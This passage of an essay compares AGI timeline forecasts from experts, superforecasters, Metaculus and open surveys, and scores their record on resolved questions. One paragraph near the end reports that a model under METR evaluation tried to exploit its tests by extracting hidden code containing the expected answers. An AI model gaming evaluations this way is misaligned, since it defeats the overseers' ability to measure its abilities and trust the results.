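More recent dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor.

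The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates for AGI, if it arrives before 2100, of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The median expert and the median superforecaster each put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 80%, so these dates leave out a 20% chance that it arrives later or never.

To include that possibility, the chance of AGI by a given year has to be multiplied by 0.8:

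P(AGI by year t) = 0.8 × P(AGI by year t, if it arrives before 2100)

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, their unconditional median is about 2057 or 2058. If the superforecasters' forecast has a similar shape, their unconditional median is about 2054 or 2055. These are approximations, because they combine the medians of two separate answers.

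Superforecasters have probably become more optimistic about AI progress since 2022 than their dates suggest. Their XPT date of 2060 allowed for the possibility that advanced AI never arrives, so it should be compared with 2054 or 2055, which is only five or six years earlier. But the newer dates are for a system that outperforms strong professionals in every desk job, which is probably harder to build than one that passes the XPT's four tests.

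Superforecasters are no longer the more sceptical group, but both groups' unconditional dates are more than twenty years later than Metaculus's. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because the panel's question covers whole occupations.

Another survey suggests that selection matters too. The 2025 forecasting survey described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* was open to anyone. The median participant expected AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task by 2030. That is twenty years earlier than the experts' 2050, even before allowing for the chance that AGI never arrives. The standard is at least as demanding as the panel's, so the wording cannot explain the gap, which probably reflects who chose to answer. The participants were not a sample of Metaculus users, but they too had chosen to forecast AI, and their date is close to the one on Metaculus.

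## Whose forecasts have fared better on questions that have resolved

Nobody can score the AGI dates yet, but all three groups have also forecast nearer events, and many of those questions have resolved. The usual measure of accuracy on a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, and guessing at random scores 0.33 on average.

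For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the XPT's superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and its domain experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. If no AI had reached gold, both groups would have scored below 0.01. One surprise can therefore dominate an average over a few questions, so two groups' averages are comparable only if both groups answered the same questions.

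### The researchers' milestones

The survey of AI researchers also asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, checked 32 of these forecasts from the 2016 survey. The researchers' median answers implied that AI would be able to do about nine of the tasks by February 2023, and Levermore judged that it could do ten. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21.

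Levermore then tested whether slower or faster forecasts would have scored better. If the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.27 (0.26 in the post's summary), and if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long, 0.29. They were about right on the overall pace, but they expected too little progress in text and coding and too much in games and robotics.

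The score of 0.21 is less impressive than it looks, because someone who had given every task a 31% chance, the share that happened (10 of 32), would have scored the same. The researchers deserve some credit, since nobody knew that share in advance. They could tell quick tasks from slow ones, but they were too doubtful about the slow ones, which cancelled out the gain. Levermore's method gave 24 of the tasks a probability of 10%, and six of those happened.

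Part of that doubt comes from the method, which rounded each forecast down to the last probability a respondent had given. The median answer on simple Python code was a 10% chance after three years and 50% after ten, which Levermore counted as 10% at five and a half years. Another part comes from Levermore's judgements of what AI could already do. Three months after the release of ChatGPT, Levermore decided that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would earn high marks. Reversing that decision would raise the score to 0.24.

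The later surveys look worse. Grace and colleagues kept the old tasks in the questionnaire whether or not they thought AI could already do them. In October 2023, the surveyed researchers' forecast for when AI could write simple Python code was still in the future, eight months after Levermore had counted the task as achieved. The question's wording partly excuses them. It asked how many years remained, so a respondent who thought the task was done had to answer zero. It also described a system given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, so a strict reader might exclude a model that had seen many sorting programs in training.

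The mathematics forecasts missed by much more. VentureBeat reported that the 2023 survey's median forecasts were 22 years for AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals (2045) and 27 years for it to solve a long-standing problem (2050). According to Todd, the December 2024 survey's date for a long-standing problem was about 2054. In September 2026, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

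How many milestones these results meet depends on the wording. The long-standing problem milestone requires an AI to take a list of such problems and solve one "without more input from humans". People may have helped a good deal with a proof found with AI, so the Riemann hypothesis alone would not show that the milestone had been met. With hundreds of problems solved, though, it would be surprising if none met the standard. The theorem milestone is stricter, because the AI must work "routinely and autonomously" and think up the theorems it proves. Solving problems that people have posed does not show that an AI can do this.

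A median date of 2054 allows some chance of an early success. If the chance had been equal in every year, a median wait of 29 years would imply about a 4% chance of success in the 21 months between the survey and the Navier–Stokes result, and a Brier score of 0.92. The researchers may have put more weight on the early years. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave the milestone a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

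This miss suggests that researchers are poor at judging which abilities will come first. It does not mean that HLMI is close, even though the 2023 respondents had expected HLMI to come first.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

In 2023, Metaculus staff scored the site's resolved AI questions, of which 64 were yes-or-no questions and 88 asked for a date or another quantity. On the yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207. For the others, the staff used the continuous ranked probability score, which treats a forecast of a date as many yes-or-no forecasts (will it happen by 2026, by 2027, and so on) and averages their Brier scores. The community scored 0.096, while spreading the probability evenly over the permitted range would have scored 0.172.

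The staff were replying to a claim that the site's AI forecasts were "near chance", which rested on a score of 0.237 for a smaller set of questions. They pointed out that even perfect probabilities earn mediocre scores when events are hard to call. If an event really has probability p, a forecaster who says p will score on average

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

which is worse than 0.207 whenever p lies between about 30% and 70%. The staff also simulated the 64 questions on the assumption that the community's probabilities were exactly right. The simulated score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

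This is good evidence against the "near chance" claim, especially for dates and quantities, where luck would almost never produce so large an advantage. But always answering 50% is a weak baseline. If 30% of the questions resolved "yes", always answering 30% would have scored 0.21. Metaculus also evaluated its own forecasts, and the questions covered topics such as AI laws and company funding as well as AI capabilities.

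The similar scores for the researchers (0.21) and the Metaculus community (0.207) don't show that the two groups forecast equally well, because the researchers answered once, years ahead of the events, while Metaculus users could revise their forecasts until a question closed.

### Benchmarks that several groups forecast

The closest thing to a direct comparison uses two AI benchmarks, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams). In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group released MATH, commissioned users of the prediction site Hypermind to forecast the best AI scores on both. For June 2022, they expected 12.7% on MATH and 57% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 68%, both far into the upper tails of the forecast distributions.

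Timing exaggerated the error on MATH. The record jumped from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question closed. If it had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and the 2022 result was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

In 2023, Steinhardt reviewed a second round of forecasts and ranked Metaculus first, about level with his own predictions. The XPT's AI experts came next, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind came last. Both June 2023 results fell well within the range Metaculus users had expected a year earlier, while the MMLU result was far outside Hypermind's range.

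The XPT groups' places in this ranking rest on weaker evidence. The tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so Steinhardt compared its 2024 forecasts with Metaculus users' August 2023 forecasts for the same year. Metaculus users gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the AI experts'. On MATH the figures were 25% and 15%. The XPT groups were therefore judged against the forecasts of a rival group that had most of an extra year's news. Two benchmarks are also very few, particularly when one new model can raise the scores on both.

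The experts did better than the superforecasters at predicting results on three benchmarks and at the Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 that the experts had given higher probabilities to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
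| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong on all four, although they also thought each result was unlikely. The four outcomes are correlated, because a group that underestimated language models in general would be wrong about all of them.

Across all 38 XPT questions that had resolved, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. For example, the experts expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the price of green hydrogen.

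Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast and possibly a little better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. The comparison pools all subjects, so it does not show that extending a trend is the best way to forecast AI.

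### The Weak AGI question's moving date

The benchmark results favour Metaculus, but the median date on its Weak AGI question has moved later. In January 2025, the median was 11 December 2026. In the autumn of 2026, the question was still open and the median was September 2027.

| Forecast recorded | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 1.9 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2.0 |
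| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 2.0 |
| By October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | about 1 |

For almost a year and a half, the forecast date for weak AGI stayed about two years away. The Decoder, an AI news site, once reported an even earlier median forecast of January 2026.

An event can happen after a forecast's median date even if the forecast was sound. The January 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance that weak AGI would arrive after October 2029, so a resolution in 2027 would fall in the middle half of its range. But it also gave a 25% chance of arrival by September 2025, and the median kept moving later in subsequent forecasts, which looks more like a persistent tendency to predict dates that are too early.

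Another possible explanation is that AI can already do what the question asks but nobody has shown it. Some XPT participants had worried that developers would not bother with the tournament's own list of tests, and the same may be true here.

The General AI question helps separate the two explanations. Its date moved more than three years later between February and October 2025, so users had become less optimistic about AI itself, which untested criteria on the easier question cannot explain. Over the following year, the General AI date moved about two and a half years earlier, while the Metaculus date for weak AGI, the easier question, moved only six weeks. If users were worried only about AI's abilities, the weak AGI date should have moved more. Over-optimism therefore probably explains much of that date's slip in 2025, and the lack of testing explains why it barely recovered in 2026.

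Untested criteria only partly excuse the Metaculus users' error, because they were forecasting when the question would resolve and could read its terms. They misjudged the question, but this is only modest evidence that they overestimate how fast AI improves.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

AI Digest ran the open 2025 survey whose median participant expected human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI compared the 421 participants' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

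| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

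Their forecasts were close on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue. They overestimated only the software score and public concern about AI, and they expected public concern to be about three times as high as it was.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did worse on FrontierMath, although it started later. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most other members' forecasts. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. Todd reviewed the past 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less.

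By 2026 the superforecasters had caught up with the experts on at least one measure. The research organisation METR estimates an AI model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute gives medians of 3.4 hours for the experts and 3.5 for the superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The superforecasters expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028, and the experts expected it in 2030.

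Even a forecaster with a strong record on AI guessed too low. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that by December AI would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours. At the time, the best model managed about five hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative because a new model had reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

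That estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks long enough to test the newest models. Cheating also makes the models harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to exploit the tests, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. The panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 may therefore be difficult to score precisely.

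Accuracy on short-range questions has so far been little help in deciding whose long-range views to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 did better than those who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests this is because people can agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise and still disagree about how much those scores matter for reaching HLMI. In the XPT, too, there was almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks to humanity.
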